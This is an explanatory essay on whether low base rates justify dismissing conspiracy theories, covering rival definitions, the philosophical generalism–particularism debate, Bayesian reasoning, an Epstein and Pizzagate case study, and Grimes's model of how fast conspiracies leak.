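# Base Rates and the Choice to Investigate or Dismiss Conspiracy Theories

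## What does it mean to investigate or dismiss a conspiracy theory?

A conspiracy is a secret plan by a group of people, usually to do something wrong or harmful. A conspiracy theory, in the rough everyday sense, is a claim that such a plan is behind some event. Official investigators usually reject the claim. There are a great many conspiracy theories. When the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground in March 2021 and blocked the Suez Canal for several days, theories connecting the ship with Hillary Clinton were circulating before the canal reopened. Harris (2022), in *Some problems with particularism*, gives this as one of several examples of how readily such theories arise.

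Most conspiracy theories are false, but a few have been true, and it can be hard to tell them apart at first. Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, listed six that were current at the time. One was that extraterrestrials were mutilating cattle with the government's knowledge, and another was that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was recording all transatlantic communications. In 2013, Edward Snowden's disclosures confirmed an NSA programme of mass surveillance, though not quite the one Keeley listed. Few readers in 1999 had time to check even those six theories carefully.

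To investigate a conspiracy theory is to spend time or money gathering and weighing evidence, whatever one believes about the theory in the meantime. To dismiss it is to reject it with little or no examination of its evidence. The base rate is the share of a class of claims that are true. A very low base rate for conspiracy theories seems to be a reason to dismiss the next one, but the rate depends on which claims are included in the class, and people who write about conspiracy theories disagree on that.

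### Three definitions

Three definitions of "conspiracy theory" are in use, and two accounts of the attacks of 11 September 2001 show how they differ. The first account is that members of the Islamist network Al-Qaeda plotted in secret, hijacked airliners and flew them into their targets. The second, the "inside job" account, is that people within the US government arranged the attacks or let them succeed.

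The broadest definition covers any theory about a conspiracy. In Keeley's version, a conspiracy theory is a proposed explanation of a historical event that gives a significant causal role to a fairly small group acting in secret. By this definition, an account of 9/11 that blames Al-Qaeda hijackers is a conspiracy theory, and so is one that blames rogue officials. The philosopher M R. X. Dentith defends an even simpler version and accepts that it includes theories about surprise parties.

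Harris uses a narrower definition, under which an allegation of conspiracy is a conspiracy theory only if it goes against the consensus of the relevant epistemic authorities, the people whose credentials or positions mark them out as experts on the matter. He leaves open whether these people are reliable, since a badly run system may hand out positions through bribery or family connections. Political power does not count as epistemic authority. Donald Trump was president when he alleged that fraud had decided the 2020 election, but the allegation was still a conspiracy theory because election-security experts and investigative journalists rejected it. A lone dissenter with credentials does not undo a consensus either. One example is Andrew Wakefield, whose 1998 paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism was published in the *Lancet*, a leading medical journal, which later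 retracted it. If the experts are seriously divided, an allegation of conspiracy is not a conspiracy theory under this definition.

The third definition is pejorative. It counts a claim about a conspiracy as a conspiracy theory only if the claim is false, irrational or unsupported. People often seem to use the term this way, as in "that's just a conspiracy theory". M. Giulia Napolitano and Kevin Reuter looked for evidence of this usage in a series of studies. In one, they asked 50 people for three necessary features of conspiracy theories, and about a third named serious defects of evidence or reasoning. Harris is not persuaded. People may think conspiracy theories are usually bad without taking badness to be part of the term's meaning, and 50 is a small sample.

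| Definition | Al-Qaeda account | "Inside job" account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any theory about a conspiracy | Conspiracy theory | Conspiracy theory |
| Conspiracy claim in conflict with recognised authorities | Not a conspiracy theory | Conspiracy theory |
| Defective claim about a conspiracy | Not a conspiracy theory, if the evidence for it is sound | Conspiracy theory, but only once someone has shown it to be false or unsupported |

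The last two rows are similar but differ in how they classify a theory that the authorities rejected and that later proved right. Under Harris's definition, the allegation of mass surveillance by the NSA was a conspiracy theory before 2013. If a conspiracy theory must be false, the allegation never was one, and everyone who called it one was mistaken.

From here on, "conspiracy theory" has the second meaning, because it is the only one for which the base rate is worth asking about. The broad definition includes every palace plot that historians accept and every conspiracy proved in criminal court. The share of true theories in that class may well be high, but it is little guide to how often the claims that investigators reject are true. If a conspiracy theory is false by definition, the share is zero and no research could change it. Softer pejorative definitions are impractical because one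 has to examine a theory to learn whether it belongs in the class, and by then one has already decided to examine it.

Under the second definition, a theory stops being a conspiracy theory once the authorities accept it. Conversely, the report that Russian hackers had penetrated the US power grid through a Vermont utility began as news and became a conspiracy theory when expert opinion changed. A count of the theories that authorities reject today would therefore include no officially confirmed cases. A fair count must classify theories by their standing when people first had to decide whether to take them seriously, even if they later turned out to be true.

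*Contrarianism, conspiracy theories, and epistemic forgeries* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It argues that opposing an official account is irrational only if that account is as rigorous as it appears, and that someone may have faked that appearance. This objection applies to anyone who treats conflict with authority as a fault in itself. Harris's definition does not treat it that way. It uses the conflict only to identify conspiracy theories and leaves open how much the conflict should count against them.

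### From Popper to generalism and particularism

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Conspiracy Theories* traces the philosophical discussion back to Karl Popper. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper attacked what he called "the conspiracy theory of society", the view that explaining a social event means finding the people who wanted it and conspired to bring it about. He thought this view was a secular descendant of the belief that the plots of the gods decide human affairs. His main objection was that plans seldom work out as intended. Much of what happens in a society is the unforeseen result of what many people do, and Popper thought the proper work of social science was to explain such results.

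Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, agreed with Popper that the conspiracy theory of society is false, but added that no sane person holds it. Even politicians who see plots everywhere try to foil them, so they must think that plots can fail. And even if some events have other causes, the world could still be full of conspiracies, most of them successful. Pigden was bothered by how people used the phrase "conspiracy theory". During the *Spycatcher* trial in Australia, over a former intelligence officer's book, counsel suggested to the British Cabinet Secretary, Sir Robert Armstrong, that the government had let a safely conservative writer publish an awkward story first. Armstrong called this "a very ingenious conspiracy theory" and said it was untrue. Pigden took him to be implying that its being a conspiracy theory was a reason to think it untrue.

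Popper's target may have been narrower than Pigden supposed. Tsapos (2025), in *Dimensions of Conspiracy*, describes a reading by Daniel Cohnitz on which Popper was criticising a method in sociology and did not object to theories about particular plots. Pigden's conclusion holds on either reading, since a mistake about how to explain society in general is no reason to reject a theory about one event. Popper's remark that conspiracies "are not very frequent" comes closer to giving such a reason, but it needs evidence. It also concerns how often conspiracies occur, which is different from the base rate, because conspiracies could be common while theories about them were nearly always wrong.

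Keeley turned to individual theories and asked whether any feature could identify the unwarranted ones in advance. He considered five: the theory contradicts an official account, the conspirators mean harm, the theory connects seemingly unrelated events, the truth is a closely guarded secret, and the case rests on what he called errant data, which are facts that the official account omits or cannot easily explain. An example of errant data is that Timothy McVeigh drove away from the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing in a car without number plates, which is odd behaviour for a careful terrorist. But the theories about Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair have all five features, and people are right to believe them. Keeley concluded that no such list can identify unwarranted theories in advance.

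He argued that a theory's real fault develops over time. Suppose someone believes that officers of one federal agency covered up their advance knowledge of the bombing. If the FBI investigates and reports no cover-up, the believer has to add the FBI to the plot. If reporters also find nothing, some of them must be in it too. The believer has to distrust more sources with each addition, until there are hardly any left to trust about anything. This is a good test for an old theory but offers little help with a new one, because it works only after other people have investigated.

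Buenting and Taylor (2010), in *Conspiracy Theories and Fortuitous Data*, named the two sides of this debate generalism and particularism. Generalism holds that "the rationality of conspiracy theories can be assessed without considering particular conspiracy theories". Particularism, which Buenting and Taylor defended, denies this and holds that each theory must be judged on its own evidence. Most philosophers writing on the subject call themselves particularists, and hardly anyone claims to be a generalist, as Boudry and Napolitano (2023) point out in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism*. They argue that either side can win by choosing its definition of "conspiracy theory", because a broad definition rules out generalism for anyone who has heard of Watergate, while a pejorative one makes everyone a generalist.

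Dentith and Tsapos (2024), in *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism*, reply that particularists argue for their definitions rather than merely stipulate them. They add that several particularists, including David Coady and Kurtis Hagen, define conspiracy theories by their conflict with an official account. So adopting such a definition does not settle the dispute between generalists and particularists. Thorpe and Kallestrup (2025), in *Genuine Generalism*, do derive generalism from a definition, but their definition includes the condition that testimony from people who know better undermines the theory from the start.

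Under Harris's definition, the two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. Harris accepts that how good a theory is depends on the evidence for and against it. He rejects the further claim that there is no evidence against conspiracy theories as a class, because he thinks their record of failure is such evidence. Dentith and Pigden (2026) reply that this kind of generalism is either true but too weak to justify dismissing any theory, or strong enough to justify dismissal but false. Here they assume that generalists want to dismiss theories as well as doubt them.

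### Believing, investigating and answering in public

Doubting a conspiracy theory is different from declining to investigate it, but the usual advice combines the two. Pigden, in *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom*, states that advice as a single rule, that one should neither believe conspiracy theories nor investigate them. A person could accept the first half without the second, just as an auditor usually expects to find the books in order but examines them anyway.

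Harris makes the same distinction in reply to Coady's worry about generalism, which is that people who are too unwilling to believe in conspiracies make it easier for conspirators to escape detection. Harris answers that one can investigate a theory while strongly doubting it, so doubt need not let anybody escape. This is logically right, but a newsroom that gives an allegation one chance in a thousand will seldom pay a reporter to spend three months on it, and Coady's worry is partly about what people in that position tend to do. But Noordhof (2025) cautions in *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories* that practical reasons to watch for malign conspiracies do not make a doubtful theory any more credible.

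A third decision is whether to discuss or rebut the theory in public. This decision can be made independently of the other two. A newspaper can work on an allegation for months and print nothing because it found nothing. A health ministry can rebut a rumour about a vaccine on the day it appears, using trial results it already holds, without a new inquiry. Whether an institution responds publicly is therefore poor evidence of whether it has investigated.

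Dismissing a conspiracy theory means both disbelieving it and choosing not to investigate its evidence. A low probability that the theory is true is a direct reason to disbelieve it, but the choice of whether to investigate also depends on how much effort that would take and what the consequences would be if the theory were true.

### Base rates, priors and likelihood ratios

The arithmetic is easier to see in medical testing. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, a base rate of 0.1 per cent. If a doctor knows nothing else about a patient, the base rate is also the prior probability, or prior, which is how likely the disease is before the doctor sees any evidence specific to that patient. Suppose also that a test for the disease comes back positive for 95 per cent of people who have it and for 5 per cent of those who do not. The 5 per cent is the false positive rate.

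If 100,000 people take the test, about 100 of them will have the disease, and 95 of those will test positive. Of the 99,900 healthy people, 4,995 will also test positive. Only 95 of the 5,090 positive results are correct, so a patient who tests positive has about a 1.9 per cent chance of being ill. Although the test is decent, most of its positive results are false because healthy people so heavily outnumber sick ones.

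The likelihood ratio gives the same answer by a shorter route. It is the number of times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false; for a positive result here it is 95 divided by 5, or 19. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

1 to 999, multiplied by 19, becomes 19 to 999, or about 1.9 per cent.

A negative result has a ratio of 5 to 95, or one nineteenth, and it lengthens the odds to roughly 1 to 19,000.

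Evidence can overcome a low prior. If a second, independent test is also positive, the chance of disease rises to about 27 per cent, and a third independent positive raises it to 87 per cent. If one contaminated machine processed all three samples, the later results add very little, just as ten websites repeating one anonymous post add little to the post. After the first positive result, the doctor is still 98 per cent sure that the patient is healthy, but she should order a second test if it is cheap and the disease is treatable.

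The prior depends on the reference class, the group of similar cases that supplies the base rate. If the patient comes from a family in which 1 person in 20 has the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 19, and a single positive result raises them to even. The same test result can therefore mean a 2 per cent or a 50 per cent chance of disease, depending on the group in which the doctor places the patient. Doctors can often look up how common a disease is in each group, but Harris doubts that even the most rigorous study could count conspiracy theories exactly, partly because it is often unclear where one theory ends and the next begins.

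## How many conspiracy theories have turned out to be true?

Nobody has produced a defensible count of the conspiracy theories that have turned out to be true. Harris bases his case for doubting such theories on their poor record, but he says only that the vast majority have been false. Calculating a base rate requires both the number of theories that proved true and the total number proposed. Both numbers depend on how the counter handles some awkward cases.

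### Counting the true ones

The closest thing to a tally comes from the podcaster Brian Dunning. As a guest on Joe Rogan's show, which has a large following among conspiracy theorists, he asked listeners to send him conspiracy theories that had come true. In *5 Conspiracy Theories that Turned Out to Be True... Maybe?*, Dunning (2014) scored the five most common replies and found that none met both of his criteria. A theory had to be specific enough for evidence to prove it false, and someone had to hold it before reporters or police uncovered the facts. "The government does things we don't know about" would fail the first criterion because almost any scandal would confirm it.

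Some real conspiracies do not count as true conspiracy theories because nobody had alleged them before they were exposed. Dunning puts the Tuskegee syphilis study in this group, since he knows of no outsider who suspected what the doctors were doing. Imhoff and Bertlich (2024), in *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?*, give the 9/11 hijackings as another example, since they know of no earlier conspiracy theory that anticipated the attacks. The number of true conspiracy theories therefore cannot be found by counting historical conspiracies.

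Whether other cases count depends on how closely the allegation has to match the facts. In the 1960s American activists suspected that the government was infiltrating and undermining their movements, and papers stolen from an FBI office in 1971 exposed COINTELPRO, a programme for doing just that. Imhoff and Bertlich count this as a suspicion that came true. Dunning does not, because he found no record of anyone making a specific and accurate claim about the programme before 1971. Sources also disagree about the National Security Agency (NSA). Harris treats the old allegation of mass surveillance as a conspiracy theory that proved true, while Imhoff and Bertlich say no theory had anticipated PRISM, the particular programme Snowden exposed. They could all be right, since claiming that the NSA spies on Americans is different from claiming that it runs PRISM.

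Dunning's score of zero is weak evidence about the base rate. He scored five examples that listeners chose, and he had no total number of theories to compare them with. His rule about timing also excludes people who suspect a plot and then prove it themselves. He leaves out Woodward and Bernstein, the reporters who exposed much of the Watergate scandal, because they assembled their story piece by piece and never announced a full theory in advance. If everyone who proves a suspicion counts as an investigator instead of a conspiracy theorist, the score will be close to zero no matter how many suspicions turn out to be true.

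The count also depends on the standard of proof. In 1999 the family of Martin Luther King Jr. won a civil suit against Loyd Jowers and unnamed co-conspirators over King's murder. A count that accepted court verdicts as proof would include the theory that a conspiracy killed King. Dunning leaves it out because criminal investigations had found that James Earl Ray was the killer. Imhoff and Bertlich warn that the truth about such claims is hard and sometimes impossible to establish, and some plots may never be discovered.

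### Counting all the theories

The total number of conspiracy theories is even harder to determine. Harris points out that it is unclear what counts as the existence of a conspiracy theory. It may be enough for one person to think of it, or someone may have to believe it. He suggests a fairly strict rule, that several people must sincerely profess the theory, and says that there are still many theories under that rule.

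One survey suggests how broad Harris's rule is. A Massey University article describes an online sample of 810 New Zealanders, 7.2 per cent of whom said it was probably or definitely true that Canada was building an army of raccoons. In the same sample, 8.3 per cent admitted to answering insincerely, and 13.3 per cent fell into one or both groups. That leaves about 5 per cent, or some 40 people, who endorsed the raccoon army and did not admit to insincerity. If even a few of them meant it, the raccoon army is a conspiracy theory under Harris's rule and counts as much towards the total as Watergate.

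Trivial events add many more theories. Donald Trump gave the farewell address of his first presidency from a stage with 17 flags. Q is the seventeenth letter of the alphabet, and some followers of QAnon, a movement that grew up around anonymous online posts signed "Q", took the flags as confirmation of their beliefs. Studies have found that people are more likely to suspect a conspiracy behind a major event than behind a minor one. But Harris argues that minor events may still produce most of the theories because there are so many more of them. Nobody has measured this. Experts never hear of many of these theories, but Harris counts them if they contradict what experts say. For example, experts blamed bad weather and piloting errors for the grounding of the *Ever Given*, so theories that involved Hillary Clinton count even if those experts never mentioned her.

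The share of true theories also depends on how a compiler counts variants. QAnon followers have said that a hologram, a clone or the actor James Woods had replaced Joe Biden, which a compiler could enter as one false theory or as three. An assassination with a hundred rumoured culprits could likewise count as one theory or a hundred. Splitting theories finely usually lowers the share of true ones, because a true theory has many variants that get the culprit or the method wrong.

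Contradictions between rival theories also limit how many can be true, even before anyone investigates them. If ten theories each name a different sole culprit for the same murder, at least nine are false, so at most 10 per cent are true. Harris uses this point to argue that most conspiracy theories must be false, even if one assumes nothing about any particular theory. The argument works only where the theories exclude each other. Officials could, for example, have had warning of an attack and also have destroyed evidence later. The limit also applies to explanations that involve no conspirators, such as the incompatible ones experts offered in the first days after the *Ever Given* ran aground. And a person who says only that the official account of the murder is wrong could be right even if all ten theories are false.

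Instead of compiling a full list of conspiracy theories, a researcher could take a sample, but the obvious sources are skewed. CREST's *Everyone is a conspiracy theorist* points out that most opinion polls ask about only one or a few conspiracy theories. The magazine Reason criticizes academic studies for including too many "Enemy Above" stories, in which the plotters are at the top of society. Imhoff and Bertlich say that most psychological research uses theories that contradict the available evidence. If hardly any of the theories in these questionnaires turned out to be true, that would mostly reflect how psychologists pick their questions.

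### An invented example

Suppose that 2,000 conspiracy theories are circulating in a country, that 12 of them are true, and that 10 of those 12 are among the 200 best-known theories. These numbers are invented.

| How the compiler counts | True | Total | Share true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every theory in circulation | 12 | 2,000 | 0.6% |
| Only the 200 best-known theories | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| Every theory, with variants merged into 500 | 12 | 500 | 2.4% |
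| Every theory, but only 4 of the 12 were right in detail | 4 | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| Every theory, plus 20 real plots that nobody had alleged | 32 | 2,020 | 1.6% |

The Tuskegee case shows why the last row is a mistake. The other rows are all defensible, so two people could agree on every fact about all 2,000 theories and still publish shares that differ by a factor of 25.

The rate is 0.6 per cent for all 2,000 theories but 5 per cent for the 200 famous ones, because only 2 of the 1,800 obscure theories, or about 0.1 per cent, are true. The moderator of an internet forum sees something like the whole 2,000, while a newspaper editor hears mainly about the 200, so the lower figure is more useful to the moderator and the higher one to the editor. But the 5 per cent may be too high, because some theories became famous only after they turned out to be true, and a list of the best-known theories drawn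 up today would include them. A fair list would contain the theories that were well known before anyone had established whether they were true.

### What the Epstein case established

Partly true theories are the hardest to score, and the crimes of the financier Jeffrey Epstein are a good test case. In 2005 the parents of a 14-year-old girl in Florida reported that Epstein had molested her, and police then identified at least 35 girls with similar stories. Sisak, Caruso and Neumeister (2026), in *FBI found little evidence Epstein ran a sex trafficking ring*, recount what followed. Federal prosecutors drafted indictments, but the US attorney in Miami, Alexander Acosta, made a deal that let Epstein plead guilty to state charges and receive an 18-month jail sentence. Newspaper stories about the deal in 2018 led prosecutors in New York to look at the case again. Federal authorities arrested Epstein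 in July 2019, and he killed himself in his cell a month later. In 2021 a jury convicted his confidant Ghislaine Maxwell, who had recruited several of the victims, and she is serving 20 years.

Officials had treated Epstein gently and had hidden the fact. Just Security's *Timeline of Jeffrey Epstein-Ghislaine Maxwell Law Enforcement Failures (1996-2025)* collects the court filings and government reports. Prosecutors negotiated the deal without telling the victims and, after agreeing to it, assured them that the case was still under investigation. In 2020 the Justice Department's ethics office found that Acosta had shown "poor judgment" and had ended the federal investigation before "significant investigative steps were completed". According to PBS News' *4 key findings in the Jeffrey Epstein report* (2026), a Republican-led House committee concluded in November 2026 that "repeated failures"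 by law enforcement and federal prosecutors had allowed the crimes Epstein committed after 2005.

On 30 January 2026 the Justice Department released more than three million pages of its records on Epstein, as a new law required. Sisak and colleagues reviewed the internal memos and found ample proof that Epstein had abused underage girls, but scant evidence that he ran a trafficking ring for powerful men. The photographs and videos from his homes implicated only Epstein and Maxwell. Investigators looked for the "client list" that the media often mentioned and did not find one. "Four or five" accusers said that other men or women had abused them, but agents judged the evidence too weak for federal charges and referred the cases to local police. Virginia Giuffre, one of the victims, said that Epstein had trafficked her and two other women to prominent men. Investigators confirmed that Epstein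 had abused Giuffre but could not confirm that he had trafficked her to others, and the two other women told investigators that it had not happened to them.

The release also contained a great deal of unverified material. Marshall's *What the 'Epstein Files' tell us about conspiracy theories* describes an FBI email, viewed more than a million times online, in which an agent recorded a supposed witness's story of people dismembering babies on a yacht. The email is authentic, but the interviewer had noted signs of possible mental illness and nothing supported the story. Marshall also looked into a rumour that someone had blacked out the word "don't" in an email. He expected the rumour to be false, but found a second copy of the email that proved the word was missing. The suggested explanation, that a search for Trump's name as "Don T" had caught the word, is still a guess, though Marshall could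 not think of a better one.

### Were the conspiracy theorists right?

QAnon had claimed far more than this. According to New Lines Magazine's *The MAGA Battle Over the Epstein Files*, followers believed that a cabal of demonic paedophiles was behind world events and that Trump would expose it in a coming "storm". They had absorbed an older theory, Pizzagate, which held that Democrats were running a child sex ring from the basement of Comet Ping Pong, a pizzeria in Washington. PERIL's *Mitigating Harms From Crisis Events* (2026) notes that the restaurant has no basement.

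Whether "they were right" depends on which of these claims one scores:

| Claim | Evidence by December 2026 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well-connected people sometimes abuse children and escape serious punishment | Epstein's plea deal | True, but too vague to identify any plot |
| Epstein abused girls with other people's help, and prosecutors made a secret deal with him | Maxwell's conviction and the Justice Department's review | True |
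| Epstein supplied girls to a ring of powerful men | A few accusers named others; investigators found too little to charge anyone | Unproven |
| A demonic cabal directs world events, and Trump will expose it | None | False |
| Democrats ran a child sex ring in the basement of Comet Ping Pong | The basement does not exist | False |

QAnon followers deserve little credit for the claim about Epstein's abuse and the secret deal. Police had identified dozens of victims years before QAnon existed, and victims, lawyers and reporters uncovered the rest. In early 2008, the claim about the deal could have been a true conspiracy theory even by Dunning's rules, because anyone who said then that the government had already settled the case in secret would have been right and would have contradicted the prosecutors.

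Pizzagate had an early connection with Epstein too. *Trump's Epstein errors breathe new life into another conspiracy theory* (Raw Story, 2026) quotes an essay by the journalist Anna Merlan, who traces the theory to October 2016. That month, a Facebook user claimed that emails on former congressman Anthony Weiner's laptop would prove that he and the Clintons had flown on Epstein's plane. Naming Epstein in 2016 required no inside knowledge, because he had pleaded guilty eight years earlier. Merlan notes that flight logs have never shown Weiner or Hillary Clinton on the plane. About five weeks after the Facebook post, a man walked into the pizzeria and started firing a gun. Yousef (2026) marked the shooting's tenth anniversary with a report on its political effects, *10 years on, how 'Pizzagate' changed political discourse in the U.S.*

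The January release revived the theory. A few weeks later, DiResta's *From Epstein to Everything* counted about 910,000 posts on X that had mentioned Pizzagate since the release, nearly three times as many as in the previous six months. People had searched the files for "pizza" and found it in roughly 900 of some three million documents, which they took as proof of a code. Reporters who read the passages found references to Manhattan pizzerias, pizza stones and a party for an under-nines football team. Comet Ping Pong itself appears in two documents, an old magazine article about Pizzagate and an anonymous tip that the FBI received in 2020.

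The 900 documents that mention pizza should hardly change anyone's mind. Their likelihood ratio is close to 1, because people who write millions of messages will sometimes mention pizza whether or not they are criminals. If the restaurant had been the centre of a ring connected with Epstein, his correspondence would probably mention it. Its absence has a ratio below 1 and counts against the theory, though only somewhat, since conspirators might have avoided writing the name down.

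DiResta describes the same loose matching in a theory about the furniture retailer Wayfair. In 2020, QAnon followers accused the company of selling missing children under the cover of overpriced listings. In 2026, an authentic receipt for $8,453 from the Epstein files went viral as proof, with people claiming it was for a single unlabelled item. Reporters reconstructed the order from nearby emails and found that it contained 25 products, including 14 outdoor lights.

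### The best case for those who feel vindicated

The Jeffrey Epstein case gives believers in conspiracy theories some support. They said that a rich man with powerful friends was abusing girls and that the authorities were protecting him, and official inquiries have largely agreed. They also demanded the files, and Congress had to pass a law to get them released. Scripps News' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026) reports that the committee then criticised the administration for botching the release. Belief in a client list had some official support too, because Attorney General Pam Bondi said on television in February 2025 that the list was on her desk. Two days earlier, an FBI supervisor had written that investigators had never found one. HeraldNet's *Epstein saga engineered as conspiratorial catnip* quotes the historian Kathryn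 Olmsted, who says that such reversals deepened suspicion and that theories about Epstein have at least some grounding in reality. Compact's *The Idiocy of the Epstein Mythology* is hostile to these theories but concedes that they have a firmer factual basis than QAnon had.

Some of the evidence that believers cite is weaker than it looks. *The conspiracy theorists who feel vindicated by the Epstein files* (The Conversation, 2026) reports that an anonymous post on the forum 4chan announced Epstein's death 38 minutes before ABC News did. The poster evidently knew early, but anyone who had heard about the emergency could have written the post, and the cause it gave, hanging and cardiac arrest, fits the official finding of suicide.

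Merlan thinks Pizzagate has lasted because it grew around "a pearl of truth", that powerful sexual predators too rarely face consequences. A little probability theory shows how much that truth can do for the specific theory. Call the vague claim V and the specific theory S. Pizzagate could not be true unless some well-connected people abused children and escaped punishment, so S implies V, and learning V alone changes the probability of S as follows:

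P(S given V) = P(S) / P(V)

Suppose that Pizzagate started with one chance in 100,000 of being true. Someone who already thought V 90 per cent likely would multiply this by about 1.1 on learning that V is true, which makes almost no difference. Someone who had given V only a 10 per cent chance would multiply it by ten, to one in 10,000. Believers can fairly tell the second person that he was naive about the powerful, but Pizzagate would still be very unlikely.

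The claim about a ring of powerful men is the hardest to score. Merlan writes of irrefutable evidence of a conspiracy that reached "the highest levels of power", which is more than Sisak and colleagues found in the records. The former US attorney Barbara McQuade told OPB's *After the release of the Epstein files* (2026) that emails and flight itineraries can start an investigation but cannot prove guilt on their own, and that she had yet to see evidence of an uncharged crime by an associate. But prosecutors and historians use different standards, and a case too weak for a jury could still describe something that happened. The 2007 investigation also stopped before prosecutors knew whether further victims might implicate other offenders, so the lack of evidence from those years counts for less than it would after a thorough search.

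Sisak and colleagues caution that reporters are still reading the files and may find things that investigators missed. *New DOJ probe opened into Jeffrey Epstein associates* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that federal prosecutors in Manhattan opened an investigation of Epstein's longtime lawyer and his accountant in September 2026. For now, a compiler would do best to list the ring as unresolved and give the share of true theories twice, first counting unresolved theories as false and then counting them as true.

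## How many real conspiracies stay hidden?

Any count of conspiracy theories that turned out to be true leaves out those that are true but still unproved. The omission is small if most real conspiracies come to light within a few years, but the count could badly understate the base rate if most never do. Nobody can count secret plots directly, but researchers have estimated how fast secrets leak. They have also used a sudden burst of scrutiny of businesses to measure how much wrongdoing normally escapes notice.

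### Grimes's model

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimates how long a conspiracy of a given size could last. Grimes assumes that conspirators generally try to keep quiet, and that a single leak by any of them, deliberate or accidental, exposes the whole plot. He leaves out the possibility that outsiders discover it.

Let p be the chance that one conspirator leaks in a given year, and N the number of conspirators. One person stays silent for the year with probability 1 − p, so all N stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N if they act independently. The chance that at least one of them leaks is therefore:

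φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats φ as a constant yearly rate of exposure, much as physicists treat radioactive decay. After t years, the probability L that the conspiracy has come to light is:

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

To find a realistic p, he used three exposed conspiracies: the NSA's PRISM programme, the Tuskegee syphilis study, and a scandal at the FBI's forensic laboratory, where analysts had given misleading testimony in criminal cases. He assumed that each had reached at least a 50 per cent chance of exposure by the time it came out, and solved for p.

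| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensic scandal | 500 | 6 | 245 |

These figures favour the conspirators. Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff, although far fewer people probably knew about PRISM, because dividing one leak among more people lowers the estimated chance that any one of them will leak. He also used the lowest of the three values for his predictions. The highest is 60 times as large and depends heavily on the start date. Grimes used 1992, when the FBI knew about the problems. Using 1932, when the laboratory opened, would cut the value to less than a tenth of that.

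With the low value, a group of 10 people has a φ of about 0.00004, so its chance of exposure over 50 years is only 0.2 per cent. Even the high value gives just 11.5 per cent. A faked Moon landing is at the other extreme, since Grimes assumes that all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its 1965 peak would have known. In that case φ is about 0.81, and the chance of exposure passes 95 per cent after 3.7 years. He made the same calculation for other theories:

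| Theory | People assumed to know | Years to a 95% chance of exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faked Moon landing | 411,000 | 3.7 |
| Climate change hoax, climate scientists only | 29,083 | 26.8 |
| Climate change hoax, with scientific organisations | 405,000 | 3.7 |
| Vaccine cover-up, two health agencies only | 22,000 | 34.8 |
| Suppressed cancer cure | 714,000 | 3.2 |

To keep the risk of exposure below 5 per cent, a conspiracy could include about 2,500 people if it had to last five years, but only about 250 if it had to last fifty.

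The original formula was wrong for groups that shrink as their members die. It multiplied the current leak rate by the number of years that had passed, so the calculated probability of exposure eventually fell, even though an exposed secret stays exposed. In *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced the product φt with the integral of φ, which adds up the rate over time. His results for groups of constant size did not change.

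The model also gives odd results for very large groups. Because φ is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so no group, however large, can reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure in less than about three years. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) applied nearly the same leak rate week by week and calculated that a conspiracy of about 887,000 drug-company employees would reach 95 per cent in 45 weeks. The yearly version gives just over three years for the same group. The choice of time unit should not affect the result, and it hardly does for groups of a few thousand, but the model's estimates of how long giant conspiracies would last are only rough.

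### Objections to the leak rate

Dentith argues in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence* that none of the three cases ended the way the model assumes, with a conspirator letting the secret slip. Each time, an outsider discovered the wrongdoing and spoke out. The arithmetic may still hold. Grimes's headcounts cover whole organisations, so p can be read as the chance that somebody in or near the organisation notices the plot and reports it. But then the number that matters is how many people are in a position to notice, which could be large even when the plot is small. The Tuskegee study fits badly on either reading. Its doctors hid the truth from their patients but published their work in medical journals, so its 25 years don't show how long 6,700 people can keep a secret.

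Dentith also distinguishes the size of a conspiracy from its structure, since many people can work on a project without knowing what it is for. The distinction matters in an example from Tsapos's *Betting on Conspiracy*, the 1986 assassination of the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme, which one theory blames on the Swedish security service and the CIA. If all of their roughly 22,400 employees had been involved, the model would give a 95 per cent chance of exposure after about 34 years, and one could rule the theory out by now. But a murder needs far fewer people, and a dozen plotters would have had about a 0.2 per cent chance of exposure in the 40 years since.

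Grimes accepts that some political conspiracies might need only a few informed people. He thinks scientific fraud is different, because anyone who worked with the data would notice the deception and would have to join in. His argument is plausible for climate science, where many separate groups check each other's results. It is less convincing for the suppressed cancer cure, because his 714,000 conspirators are the entire staffs of eight drug companies, including accountants and others who wouldn't work with the data.

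Overcounting the people who knew a secret can also make the model underestimate the chance of exposure. Suppose only 300 people at the NSA had known about PRISM. The leak rate per person would then be about 100 times Grimes's figure, and at that rate a Moon hoax known to just 100 people would have had an 87 per cent chance of exposure within 50 years.

Tsapos objects, more basically, that all three cases are conspiracies that came to light. The sample excludes conspiracies that stay secret for good, so p is the leak rate only among those that eventually fail. She concludes that the model either overstates leakage, quite possibly by a great deal, or is no guide to whether a given conspiracy could have lasted.

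Grimes conceded that using exposed cases might make his estimate of p too high, but thought his other cautious assumptions made it more likely that the true value was higher than his estimate. He added that even fairly small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly, but Watergate is also an exposed case, so it doesn't address the bias. The generous headcounts do help, but nobody can tell whether they offset the bias without knowing how many conspiracies are missing from the sample.

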